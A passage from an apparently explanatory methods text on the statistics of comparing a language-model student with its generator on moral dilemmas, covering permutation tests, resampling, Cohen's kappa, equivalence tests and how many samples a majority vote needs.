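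For graded measures, such as the corrected squared bias, Potash's method is more suitable. It takes the difference between two models on each question, flips the signs at random 20,000 times, and counts how often the average is as large as the observed one. If the models were equally good, flipping the signs would have no systematic effect on the average.

Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole dilemmas. The experimenter draws 1,000 dilemmas at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps every verdict and wording for each one. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the result depends on which dilemmas happened to be in the test. Huang calculated intervals this way from at most 18 dilemmas, despite making about 1.35 million requests, because more requests about the same dilemmas don't make them more representative.

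The 100-case example shows how quickly repeated samples stop helping. The table gives the standard error of the generator's accuracy, which is the typical difference between its measured accuracy and its true accuracy on all dilemmas of this kind.

| Cases | Samples per case | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

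Student models add another level to the resampling. If the experimenter trains five students of the same kind, the resampling should also draw from those five. Otherwise, the interval will describe one training run rather than the method.

### Whether the errors are the same errors

A student that has only reduced noise should be wrong on the same cases as its generator. In the example, the generator's modal verdict is wrong on 300 dilemmas and the student's on 280, and they share 240 of these errors. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 84. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of dilemmas, compared with 58.8% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.588)/(1 − 0.588), or 0.76.

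Noise lowers this figure even when nothing else has changed. On the 100 cases, a perfect copy of the generator, sampled once, would be wrong on 36.5 cases on average and share only 22.5 of those errors with the original, giving a kappa of 0.40. An experimenter who compared single verdicts might take this as a sign that the student had developed its own judgment, but comparing modal verdicts avoids the problem.

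A high kappa doesn't prove that the student copied its errors from the generator, because unrelated models often make the same mistakes. In Hardy and Kim's study, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with those of human experts, and combining models often made their ratings a worse match for pupils' learning. The student's overlap with its generator is therefore more informative when compared with the base model's overlap with the same generator. If kappa was 0.70 before training and 0.76 afterwards, training accounts for little of the overlap.

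### Showing that no bias was corrected

To show that a student has *only* reduced noise, an experimenter needs an equivalence test, which requires first stating how large a change would matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test would miss almost any difference.

Suppose the experimenter treats a net change of less than 2 points in modal accuracy as negligible. The student passes if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and +2. With 1,000 dilemmas and 100 changed verdicts, the interval extends about 1.6 points in each direction, so the student passes only if the numbers of fixed and spoiled verdicts differ by no more than two. Even if the true change is zero, about 2,100 dilemmas are needed for an 80% chance of passing.

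A net change of zero could still consist of 50 corrections and 50 new errors, so to rule out corrections, the experimenter has to put an upper limit on the share of wrong modal verdicts that the student fixes. The 100-case set has only 30 wrong modal verdicts, and a student that fixes none of them could still, at 95% confidence, have a true correction rate of up to 9.5%. With 300 wrong modal verdicts and no fixes, the limit falls to 1%. In practice, a few near ties will change sides by chance. If the experimenter treats a rate below 5% as negligible, the student can fix up to eight of the 300 and the upper limit will still be below 5%.

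### How many samples per case

The number of samples depends on whether the experimenter needs a total for the whole test or a decision about each case. For the total squared bias, two samples per case are enough, because the corrected estimate is the share of cases on which both samples are wrong. With 1,000 cases like those in the example, the estimate's standard error is 1.3 points. Unlimited samples per case would only reduce it to 0.9.

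Sorting cases by their most common verdict takes far more samples. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the generator's less common answer, for three sizes of underlying majority.

| Samples | True split 55–45 | True split 60–40 | True split 70–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 25% | 8% |
| 31 | 29% | 13% | 1% |
| 101 | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 301 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The exact probability that 31 samples put a 60–40 case in the wrong group is 12.8%. Of the 100 cases, 31 samples would put about three in the wrong group, nearly all of them from the 20 where the generator is right 60% of the time. With 101 samples, the expected number in the wrong group is 0.4.

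Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, prove a rule for such votes that also covers questions with more than two options, such as the five verdicts of the Reddit study. In the yes/no case, it agrees with Wang and colleagues' bound. If Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, then 2 × log(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough to keep the chance of a wrong result below δ. For a 60–40 split and a 5% chance of error, the rule gives 150 samples, which is cautious, since 67 are enough for a yes/no question. They also prove that no vote can avoid this dependence on the gap in the hardest cases. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples, so a yes/no question with a 55–45 split needs about 270.

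Not every case needs that many samples. The experimenter can start with 31, accept the modal verdict where the split is lopsided, and take several hundred more where it is close. The experimenter should fix the rule for adding samples in advance, since someone who stops as soon as the majority looks right will overestimate how often the majority is right. Cases that remain close after 300 samples can count as too close to call.
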